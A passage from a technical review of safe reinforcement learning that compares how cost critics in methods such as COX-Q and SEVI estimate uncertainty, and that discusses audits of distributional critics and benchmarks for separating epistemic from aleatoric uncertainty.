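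$$\eta^*=\min\!\left(\eta,\;\frac{d-\bar Q_c}{s}\right)$$

Here η is the longest step allowed, $\bar Q_c$ is the critics' mean cost prediction, and s is the rate at which that prediction rises along the chosen direction. With a limit d of 5, a mean of 4, a rate of 0.5 and a maximum step of 6, the agent takes a step of 2. If the mean is already above the limit and the step would raise it further, the length is zero. If the step would lower the mean, the agent takes it in full. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step to the actual costs of recent data, so that exploration shrinks when those costs exceed the limit. (As printed, the formula for this adjustment would do the opposite, which is probably a sign error.)

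COX-Q calculates its budget from the mean cost rather than the optimistic estimate, which gives some protection against noise. The passage has an optimistic estimate of 1.8, but its mean cost of 6 is over the limit, so the agent won't shift its action towards higher cost there. This doesn't prevent the other two errors. On the wet floor and the metal ramp, the predicted mean is itself too low, so the formula gives a large budget and allows a full step.

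COX-Q tries to prevent underestimates of cost with truncated quantile critics. Training pushes the policy toward actions with low predicted cost, including those whose cost is underestimated, and bootstrapped targets then spread the error to earlier states. COX-Q pools the quantiles from its cost critics, drops the lowest few, and uses the rest as training targets. For reward, it drops the highest values instead. Suppose two cost critics predict quantiles of 0, 0, 2, 10 and 0, 1, 3, 12. The mean of all eight values is 3.5, and without the two lowest it is about 4.7. Truncation can't help with a hazard that hasn't happened yet, because if every predicted quantile is zero, the mean stays at zero after the lowest are dropped.

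### What the budget achieved

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on three sets of simulated tasks. In the first, four robots had to walk or run without exceeding a speed limit. Over ten seeds, COX-Q soon reached test costs near zero, and its training costs stayed close to the budget. Each of the other methods that reuse old data exceeded the budget in at least one task. When Li and colleagues replaced COX-Q's exploration with ORAC's and kept the critics, training costs rose above the budget. Much of the gain in reward came from the critics, since COX-Q got more reward than the baselines even without optimistic exploration.

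In five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the exploration rule made little difference. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Most steps had zero cost, and the critics underestimated the cost early on, so the agent exceeded the limit in both training and testing before it learned to comply. Truncating many quantiles would have slowed learning, so Li and colleagues dropped none and trained the policy on a cautious CVaR estimate. They conclude that when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is underestimated cost rather than the exploration rule.

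The third set used a driving simulator with an overtaking task, an intersection and a T-junction. The table combines the three scenarios. Training lasted 512,000 steps in each, and testing covered 6,000 episodes in total.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions and road departures in testing | Timeouts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID, trained only on its current policy's data | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
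| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL, with deliberately high cost estimates | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC's exploration with truncated critics | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had 57% fewer unsafe events in training than the version that used ORAC's exploration, which is the clearest evidence that bounding optimism works. It had more unsafe events in training than CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, but CAL had almost twice as many accidents as COX-Q in testing. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

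The limit in this test was 0.01, while a single collision cost 10, so the agent was over the limit throughout training. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment of the maximum step, which would otherwise have shrunk exploration to nothing. The test is therefore better evidence about the choice of direction than about the budget. It also shows that a strict limit guarantees little during learning, since COX-Q still had thousands of unsafe events.

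Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q can't reliably control costs early in training, when its cost estimates are poor. They suggest combining it with a learned model of the environment or with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which an agent can still avoid harm.

### A separate threshold for ignorance

In Recovery RL, a recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also makes it take over if the prediction is based on too little data. This can block an action with a low predicted risk that COX-Q's budget would allow.

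SEVI gets both figures from one network, using a method from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). The network treats each training target as a noisy measurement and outputs four numbers. The first, m, is the best estimate of the risk, expressed as log-odds. The second, ν, is the evidence for that estimate, as if it rested on ν earlier measurements. The last two, α and β, describe how noisy the measurements are. The noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by the evidence:

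$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

If m = −1, ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 2, the predicted risk is 27% and the epistemic variance is 1. SEVI's hardware task sets thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for epistemic variance, so the recovery policy takes over because the variance is too high. With ν = 4, the variance would be 0.25 and the robot would carry out the action. In practice, SEVI runs two such critics and uses the higher of their two risks and the higher of their two variances.

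Before the main training starts, the recovery policy learns from 150 to 200 demonstrations per task. In each demonstration, a person steers the robot away from a near-failure. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds once for each task, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered the final success rate by less than 9% in every task.

SEVI was tested on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut on a peg, and on a real arm that plugs in a USB connector. The hardware figures come from three training sessions of three hours each. Success is measured on the final policy, and unsafe events are counted over all of training.

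| Method | Blocks: success | Unsafe events | Nut: success | Unsafe events | USB: success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy (SERL) | 67% | 270 | 52% | 450 | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery, ordinary critic | 75% | 220 | 61% | 358 | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery, evidential critic, risk only | 77% | 234 | 63% | 360 | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 81% | 154 | 67% | 310 | 83% | 15 |

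With the risk threshold alone, the evidential critic was no safer than an ordinary one in simulation. Adding the uncertainty threshold cut unsafe events by 34%, 14% and 53% in the three tasks. The uncertainty threshold alone did worse overall than the risk threshold alone, so the two seem to detect different things.

Part of the improvement may come from intervening more often. Adding a second threshold while leaving the first unchanged can only make the gate more sensitive, and lowering the risk threshold might also have prevented some of the unsafe events. A fair comparison would match the number of interventions. However, the higher success rates suggest that SEVI wasn't simply restricting the robot.

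### Does the evidence measure ignorance?

Several researchers doubt that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, analyse the loss that SEVI adopts. Its main term measures how well the predicted distribution fits the data, but ν and β affect that distribution only through its squared width:

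$$w^2=\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}$$

In the example above, with ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 2, the squared width is 4/3. Changing ν to 4 and β to 3.2 leaves it at 4/3, so both versions fit any dataset equally well. But the epistemic variance is 1 in the first version and 0.4 in the second, so SEVI's threshold of 0.45 would stop the robot in one case and not in the other.

A penalty term in the loss breaks the tie by multiplying the size of each prediction error by 2ν + α. This pushes the evidence down wherever the network's predictions are wrong, whether because it has seen too little data or because the data is noisy. When Meinert and colleagues trained a network on a signal with much more noise on one side, some of that noise showed up as epistemic uncertainty. Dividing each error by the predicted width largely corrected this, but SEVI uses the original penalty.

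This confusion makes SEVI more cautious. SEVI clips its targets to between 0.01 and 0.99, so if a hazard causes a violation at random one time in ten, their log-odds jump between −4.6 and 4.6, with a variance of about 7.6. The recovery policy takes over while the epistemic variance is above 0.45, which lasts until the evidence reaches 17. With more evidence, SEVI allows the action because a 10% risk is far below its risk threshold of 0.65. SEVI therefore isn't drawn towards noise, but it also doesn't block moderate risks once they are well measured. The same confusion would be more dangerous in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses an evidential critic partly for optimistic exploration, because the agent could be drawn towards noise that the critic counts as epistemic uncertainty.

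Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty reported by evidential networks with a direct measure of ignorance. They drew 100 fresh datasets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, particularly where there was no training data. Without a penalty term, networks trained repeatedly on the same data gave very different answers. Adding one made the answers more stable, but its strength largely determined how much uncertainty the network reported.

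In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found a related fault, mainly in classifiers. Common training objectives fit the network to a target distribution that doesn't depend on how much data it has seen, so the network's uncertainty needn't disappear even with unlimited data. They conclude that such networks detect unfamiliar inputs despite their poor uncertainty estimates.

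SEVI only needs to detect when epistemic uncertainty is high. Meinert and colleagues accept that the exact value matters less if a high one triggers a fallback, and Shithil and Liu offer some evidence that their detector responds to data. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures recorded at a spot between two ports on the circuit board, where the arm tends to get stuck. The epistemic variance fell with each increase in data. Its standard deviation across three retrained critics never exceeded about 0.10, so the instability that Jürgens and colleagues describe was limited in this case.

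SEVI can catch confident guesses about unfamiliar situations, but it still misses many unsafe runs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists overconfidence on inputs far from the training data among the known weaknesses of evidential methods, which is the error on the metal ramp. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI recognised 57% of the unsafe USB runs. An ensemble of five critics recognised 43% and took 8.2 milliseconds per action to compute, compared with 2.6 for SEVI.

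SEVI can't detect the danger of the wet floor. After a hundred safe crossings, all of its training targets equal the minimum value of 0.01, and the critic predicts them accurately. Nothing lowers the evidence, so the action passes both tests. The coverage experiment doesn't apply to this case because its critics trained on recorded failures, and this case has none.

### Disagreement that tightens and loosens a shield

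*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses critics that predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next 25 steps, or half a second. Disagreement between the critics affects the shield, but there is no separate threshold for epistemic uncertainty.

First, it lowers the safety score. The score is a CVaR at level 0.4 over five critics, which is the average of the two most pessimistic. If the critics put the chance of staying upright at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the mean is 0.75 but the score is 0.50. Second, disagreement loosens the correction that follows. When the proposed action $u_0$ falls short of the safety condition by an amount b, the shield changes it to

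$$u^*=u_0+\frac{b}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,a$$

Here a is the gradient of predicted safety with respect to the action, σ is the critics' standard deviation, and λ_s is a constant. A larger σ gives a smaller correction. The stated purpose is to allow a larger violation of the safety condition only where the critics are uncertain.

At the published setting of λ_s = 1,000, this loosening is usually slight. If the gradient has length 1 and σ is 0.5, the correction shrinks by 0.025%. But if the critics predict that the action hardly affects safety, with a gradient of length 0.01, the correction falls to 29% of its full size. That prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and the robot's actions are then corrected least where the critics' predictions differ widely.

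The critics learn mainly from recorded outcomes and less from their own predictions. The method stores safe and unsafe experiences separately and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones, so that the critics don't forget rare falls. This makes them very sensitive to a hazard once it has caused a fall. If the hundred crossings of the wet floor were the only data and one of them ended in an immediate fall, the critics would learn a fall probability of about 80%. Before that first fall, all the critics would predict that the floor is safe.

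The shield can therefore catch one critic's confident guess if the others disagree, but not a guess that all five share. The robot has no incentive to seek out noise, because disagreement lowers the safety score and the method gives no bonus for exploring.

In simulation, the robot faced random errors in its movements and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. It stayed up more often than one without a shield, and generally more often than one with a shield that looks only a single step ahead. The critics also gave earlier warning than SafeFall, an existing fall predictor:

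| | Flat ground: new critics | SafeFall | Uneven ground: new critics | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a fall, in steps | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

The new critics missed fewer falls than SafeFall but raised more false alarms. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of about 0.6 for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with error rates this low. SafeFall has no ensemble, but it also labels its training data differently, so the comparison doesn't show what the ensemble contributed.

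The main ablation varied the critics' horizon, and 25 steps worked best overall. With a single step, the shield reacted too late. With 50, it became too cautious and sometimes lowered the success rate. No ablation removed the ensemble, the CVaR or the loosening term, so the experiments don't show whether the shield's treatment of uncertainty prevented any falls.

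## Do learned uncertainty estimates match the real risks?

Tests of safe-exploration methods usually count accidents and rewards, which depend on much more than the critic's estimates. In a 2026 audit, Prasad tested the estimates directly by comparing game-playing agents' learned distributions with the outcomes of thousands of replays from the same situations. The audited critics predicted reward rather than cost, but like most distributional cost critics, they learned from bootstrapped targets.

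### Replaying the same moment

Prasad trained 33 agents on MinAtar's simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, using three kinds of distributional critic. QR-DQN predicts a fixed set of quantiles. IQN is the implicit quantile network that the extended version of WCSAC uses for costs. C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns.

In each state, the audit takes the two actions with the highest predicted means and measures the trade-off in risk that the critic predicts between them:

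$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|q_i(a_1)-q_i(a_2)|-|\mu_1-\mu_2|$$

Δ is the average distance between matching quantiles minus the distance between the means. If one action has predicted returns of 4, 4, 4, 4 and another has 0, 2, 6, 8, the means are equal and the quantiles differ by 3 on average, so Δ is 3. A cautious agent would prefer the first action. If the second action's returns were 5, 6, 7, 8 instead, it would be better at every quantile, so there would be no trade-off. Both distances would be 2.5 and Δ would be 0.

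Prasad let each agent play, collected 2,000 different states, ranked them by Δ and picked 49 from across the ranking. For each of the two actions in a state, Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts from a saved copy of that state, taking the action first and then following the agent's usual policy. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the rollout returns could plausibly support at 95% confidence, and as confirmed if the measured Δ was larger than the Δ between two halves of a single action's rollouts, which can only be noise.

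### Trade-offs that didn't exist

The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs that the audit refuted, for the top 2% of each ranking and for the rest.

| Critic | Breakout: top 2% | Rest | Seaquest: top 2% | Rest | Asterix: top 2% | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 20% | 84% | 15% | 66% | 5% |
| C51 | 81% | 10% | 95% | 16% | 57% | 5% |
| IQN | 64% | 7% | 79% | 7% | 40% | 8% |

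After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The correlation between predicted and measured trade-offs was between −0.11 and 0.08.

Small predicted trade-offs are hard to refute, so the lower refutation rates outside the top 2% don't mean that those predictions were better. To allow for this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its states and repeated the test. The audit refuted 81% of the largest shuffled predictions and 79% of the largest real ones, so the critics did no better than chance at assigning their largest trade-offs to the right states.

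In a fifth of the top Breakout states, the agent had already missed the ball, and all 2,000 rollouts ended with the same return. The critics still predicted wide distributions that crossed, with Δ as high as 0.44.

An audit that confirms nothing might be too weak to detect real risks, so Prasad also ran the audit on a task with known risks. At each step along a short corridor, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that adds or subtracts a known amount with equal chance. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had no trade-off. Predicted and true trade-offs had a correlation of 0.92. In a version with gambles as small as 0.05, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every gamble size.

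### Does the advice help anyway?

A critic can be wrong about the size of a risk and still identify the safer action. To test this, Prasad took the highest-ranked states in which one action had a better true CVaR, and compared choosing the action with the better predicted CVaR to choosing the one with the higher predicted mean. The table gives the results for QR-DQN at level 0.1. The loss is how far the chosen action's true CVaR fell short of the best available.

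| Game | States | Safer action chosen by CVaR | By mean | Loss with CVaR | With mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The predicted CVaR helped in Breakout but was worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN also helped in Breakout, but it performed at chance in Seaquest and worse than the mean in Asterix. With C51, the mean was the better guide in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance which case applies.

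The success in Breakout may have little to do with risk. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the safer action in these states was probably also better on average, yet it had the higher predicted mean only 44% of the time. The lower quantiles may just have ranked the two actions more accurately than the means did.

### Where the errors come from

Prasad attributes the false trade-offs to the training process. In Breakout, they were present after 500,000 of 3 million training steps, and the refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88% while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. All three kinds of critic produced them, so the way a critic represents a distribution seems to matter little. But all three train on their own predicted distributions while the policy keeps changing. Ranking states by Δ then makes the problem worse, because the largest of many noisy estimates tend to have the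 largest errors.

The corridor task complicates this explanation, because its critics also learned from bootstrapped targets but estimated the risks correctly. In that task, the random outcome immediately follows the action, and the observation shows how large it is. In the games, any difference in risk between two good actions is slight and may appear only many steps later, so training errors can easily hide it. The experiments don't isolate which part of training causes the errors.

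The errors also differ from one training run to the next. When Prasad checked a large false trade-off against agents trained with other random seeds, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of it. Averaging several critics should therefore cancel much of the error. An ensemble of five reduced the refutation rate for the largest predictions from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. But the correlation with the true trade-offs stayed near zero, at 0.14, 0.12 and −0.11, so averaging removed some false risks but did not make the predictions track the real ones.

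This test averaged the members' quantiles, so it does not show whether disagreement between the members would reveal the false trade-offs. The variation between seeds suggests that it might. If so, an agent could treat the false trade-offs as epistemic uncertainty instead of real risk.

Two other repairs failed. For agents trained to maximise their CVaR, 88–98% of the largest predicted trade-offs were refuted. Prasad also rescaled the predictions to fit measured trade-offs on one set of states and tested them on another. This worked well in the corridor, but in the games it shrank the largest predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the critics passed the audit only because they no longer predicted any real trade-off. The networks are not too small for the task, since a separate experiment showed that they can fit the true distributions when trained on them directly.

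### Two ways to get the audit wrong

Prasad's first two attempts gave convincing but false results. Copying a simulator's state usually copies its random number generator too, so every restart replays the same future. This fault in the first audit made every action look risk-free and every predicted trade-off look false. Prasad noticed only because a game with random events had become repeatable. Giving each restarted copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

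The second audit used too few rollouts. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the measured Δ is always above zero, by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 200 rollouts in a highly random Breakout state, this noise averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in one of every twenty comparisons. Prasad counted any Δ above a small fixed threshold as real, so the audit appeared to confirm two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs. The final audit used ten times as many rollouts and estimated the noise separately for each state.

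### From rewards to safety costs

The audit doesn't show that cost critics are equally unreliable. It covers agents playing games in which the best two actions rarely differ in risk. A safety critic may have to compare a windy gap with a calm detour, which is closer to the corridor task. The audit also tests only differences between actions, so a critic that underestimates the cost of both actions by 10 would pass, even though an agent relying on it could break its cost limit.

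*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) compares a quantile cost critic's predictions with real costs. The critic predicts future collisions, dangerous tilting and similar faults of a simulated four-legged robot, and its predictions determine which terrain the robot practises on. Its mean prediction had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the cost that followed. In the 10% of states with the highest predicted CVaR, the robot's body hit something within two seconds 6.9 times as often as in an average state.

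This critic also learned from bootstrapped targets, so this training can produce informative predictions of cost. But the comparison is between states, such as a robot walking on flat ground and one stumbling on stairs, which differ far more than two good actions in the same state. The critic doesn't take an action as input. A rank correlation also ignores scale. If every prediction were half the true cost, the ranking would still be perfect, but an action with a true cost of 8 would pass a limit of 5 because its predicted cost would be 4.

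Cost critics have estimated the scale of costs poorly. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared a critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier severely underestimated costs and often exceeded its cost limit. To correct this, the paper adds a multiple of the standard deviation across an ensemble of critics to their mean prediction. The corrected estimate was above the true cost in two example tasks. A large enough multiple will raise estimates above the true cost on average, even if the critics' disagreement doesn't match their errors. Hou and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and error across their trained policies.

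### Unfamiliar inputs and noisy ones

Charpentier and colleagues had earlier compared four ways of estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning. They added each method to the same basic agent and trained it on three small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. The first method, dropout, measures how much the predictions vary when different neurons are switched off. The second uses an ensemble of up to 80 networks. The third, deep kernel learning, is less certain the further the network's internal representation of a state is from stored reference points. The fourth, an evidential network, estimates how common a state was in training and uses this as its evidence, whereas SEVI's network outputs the amount of evidence directly.

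They set four requirements. Epistemic uncertainty should fall during training and rise in unfamiliar environments. Agents that choose actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution should also learn faster and cope better with changed environments than agents that sample from the aleatoric one.

Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. To test unfamiliar inputs, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the observations with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network recognised these states as unfamiliar very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Both successful methods are mathematically guaranteed to give high uncertainty for extreme inputs. However, deep kernel learning doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

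Agents learned faster when they sampled from the epistemic distribution, as the earlier comparison of actions K and U would suggest. They also earned more reward when Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the observations, actions or physics after training. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and no method came with a guarantee for them.

The noise in these tests appeared only after training. It made the environment unfamiliar, so a rise in epistemic uncertainty was the correct response. The study never varied the environment's randomness during training while holding the amount of data fixed, so it can't show whether the aleatoric estimates were accurate or whether ordinary randomness inflated the epistemic ones.

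Pure noise is also easy to recognise as unfamiliar. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on data about white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones in the data, and the best methods separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. When the comparison included only wines at equal distances from the training data, none of those methods scored above 0.57, and ensembles did best, at 0.67. A method that recognises pure noise may therefore miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar readings, such as a robot's usual speed on a new surface.

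### Comparing estimates with a known answer

The wine test was a side experiment to the main benchmark, in which Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, so they could calculate both uncertainties exactly. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

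Their target for epistemic uncertainty includes the model's own error. With squared errors it is

$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\mid\text{data}\big]+\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{data}]-\hat y(x)\big)^2$$

where f is the unknown true function and ŷ is the model's prediction. Suppose the data leaves a robot's metal ramp equally likely to cost 0 or 20. The first term is then 100. If every critic in an ensemble predicts a cost of 2, the second term adds 64, while the ensemble's disagreement is 0. All 17 methods tracked the first term better than the sum, so they tended to miss errors of this kind.

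An evidential regression network was among the two worst methods in this benchmark, but Shithil and Liu found their evidential critic the best of four on robot tasks. The table shows the average of the share of unsafe runs that each critic classified as unsafe and the share of safe runs that it classified as safe. Random guessing would score 0.5. The second figure in each cell is for altered scenes.

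| Task | Ordinary critic | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.69 | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.93, 0.80 |
| Nut | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.65 |
| USB | 0.70, 0.58 | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.74 |

Every critic did worse in altered scenes. On the USB task, SEVI's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the ensemble's did, with an average gap in familiar scenes of 0.07 for SEVI and 0.38 for the ensemble. But these tests measure failure prediction, which a critic can do well without separating chance from ignorance. Shithil and Liu showed that the epistemic estimate falls with more data, but they didn't report how it responds when only the randomness changes.

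### Does only the right estimate move?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) concluded that no existing method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. The two estimates had correlations of at least 0.78 on a large image collection. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that the estimates can be correlated and still correct, since the same images may be both ambiguous and rare. They propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time.

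In one experiment they trained image classifiers and other models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other they gave a growing share of the training examples random labels, which should change only the aleatoric one. The score combines four correlations:

$$\mathrm{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

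Here $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the losses of accuracy caused by noisy labels and by missing data. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty for both estimates would score about 0.5, because it would get the first two terms right and the last two wrong.

Most methods did well on the first two terms, but none did consistently well on the last two. An ensemble trained on the large image collection scored 0.25. Its epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with label noise (0.02), but its aleatoric estimate was almost perfectly correlated with the amount of data (0.95). An ensemble that started from one pretrained network scored 0.55, no better than using the total uncertainty for both estimates.

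Results from one setting don't carry over well to another. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents that steer a robot among people. Dropout could identify the source of the uncertainty if the dropout rate was right, but the ensemble always gave high epistemic uncertainty and couldn't separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. A designer therefore has to test the critic that the robot will use.

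### A test for a cost critic

The designer needs a simulator where they can adjust both the amount of data and the randomness. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) used a maze with three bridges over lava to show the two uncertainties separately, and a similar maze would work here. Crossing a bridge would have a random cost, normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation σ, and the training data would contain n crossings.

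The number of crossings has to grow in proportion to σ² to keep the epistemic uncertainty constant, because noisier costs make the mean harder to learn. The variance of an average of n costs is σ²/n. If σ rises from 2 to 8 while the number of crossings stays at 200, this variance rises from 0.02 to 0.32. A correct epistemic estimate would then rise too, and the critic would seem to fail.

| Test | σ | Crossings n | Correct aleatoric variance | Correct epistemic variance |
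|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 4 | 50 | 16 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 200 | 16 | 0.08 |
| | 4 | 800 | 16 | 0.02 |
| More noise | 2 | 50 | 4 | 0.08 |
| | 4 | 200 | 16 | 0.08 |
| | 8 | 800 | 64 | 0.08 |

The epistemic estimate should fall sixteenfold in the first test, and the aleatoric estimate should rise sixteenfold in the second. In each test, the other estimate should not change. The designer should report the factor by which each estimate changes as well as the correlations, since an estimate that rises linearly from 1.00 to 1.01 has a perfect correlation even though it barely changes.

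A script should choose the crossings, because a cautious agent would avoid the noisy bridge and so change n. Every critic should get the same number of training updates, and the designer should repeat each setting with about ten random seeds. If the final critic will start from a pretrained network, the test critics should too.

Neural networks don't average their data exactly, so σ²/n is only a guide to the epistemic variance. The designer can check it directly by training critics on many fresh datasets of the same size and recording how much their predictions vary, as Jürgens and colleagues did. The designer should also compare the average prediction with the true mean of 40, to catch an error that all the critics share.

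Noise that raises the critic's epistemic estimate could lead an optimistic agent back to a random hazard. A cautious agent could also avoid a safe bridge because missing data has raised the aleatoric estimate.

Next, the designer should move the bridge further away. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends tracking how disagreement and predicted cost change with the number of steps ahead, rather than only one-step averages. If the bridge is 20 steps away, the steps before it incur no cost and involve no uncertainty, and γ is 0.99, both variances should shrink by a third. If the epistemic estimate drops to almost zero instead, the bootstrapped targets have hidden the uncertainty.

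The estimates also have to lead to the right decision. Suppose two well-tested bridges both have a mean of 40, but standard deviations of 2 and 8. Their CVaRs at level 0.1 are then 43.5 and 54, so with a limit of 50, the critic should accept the first and reject the second. In a real task without known answers, the designer can restart the simulator and measure the true CVaRs, focusing on states where the predictions would change the agent's choice. Prasad's 9.6 million rollouts cost less than $9 in computing time.

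One bridge should have no crossings in the data. The critic's epistemic estimate for that bridge should be higher than for any bridge it has trained on, whether the bridge looks nothing like the others or differs only in combining familiar features in a new way.
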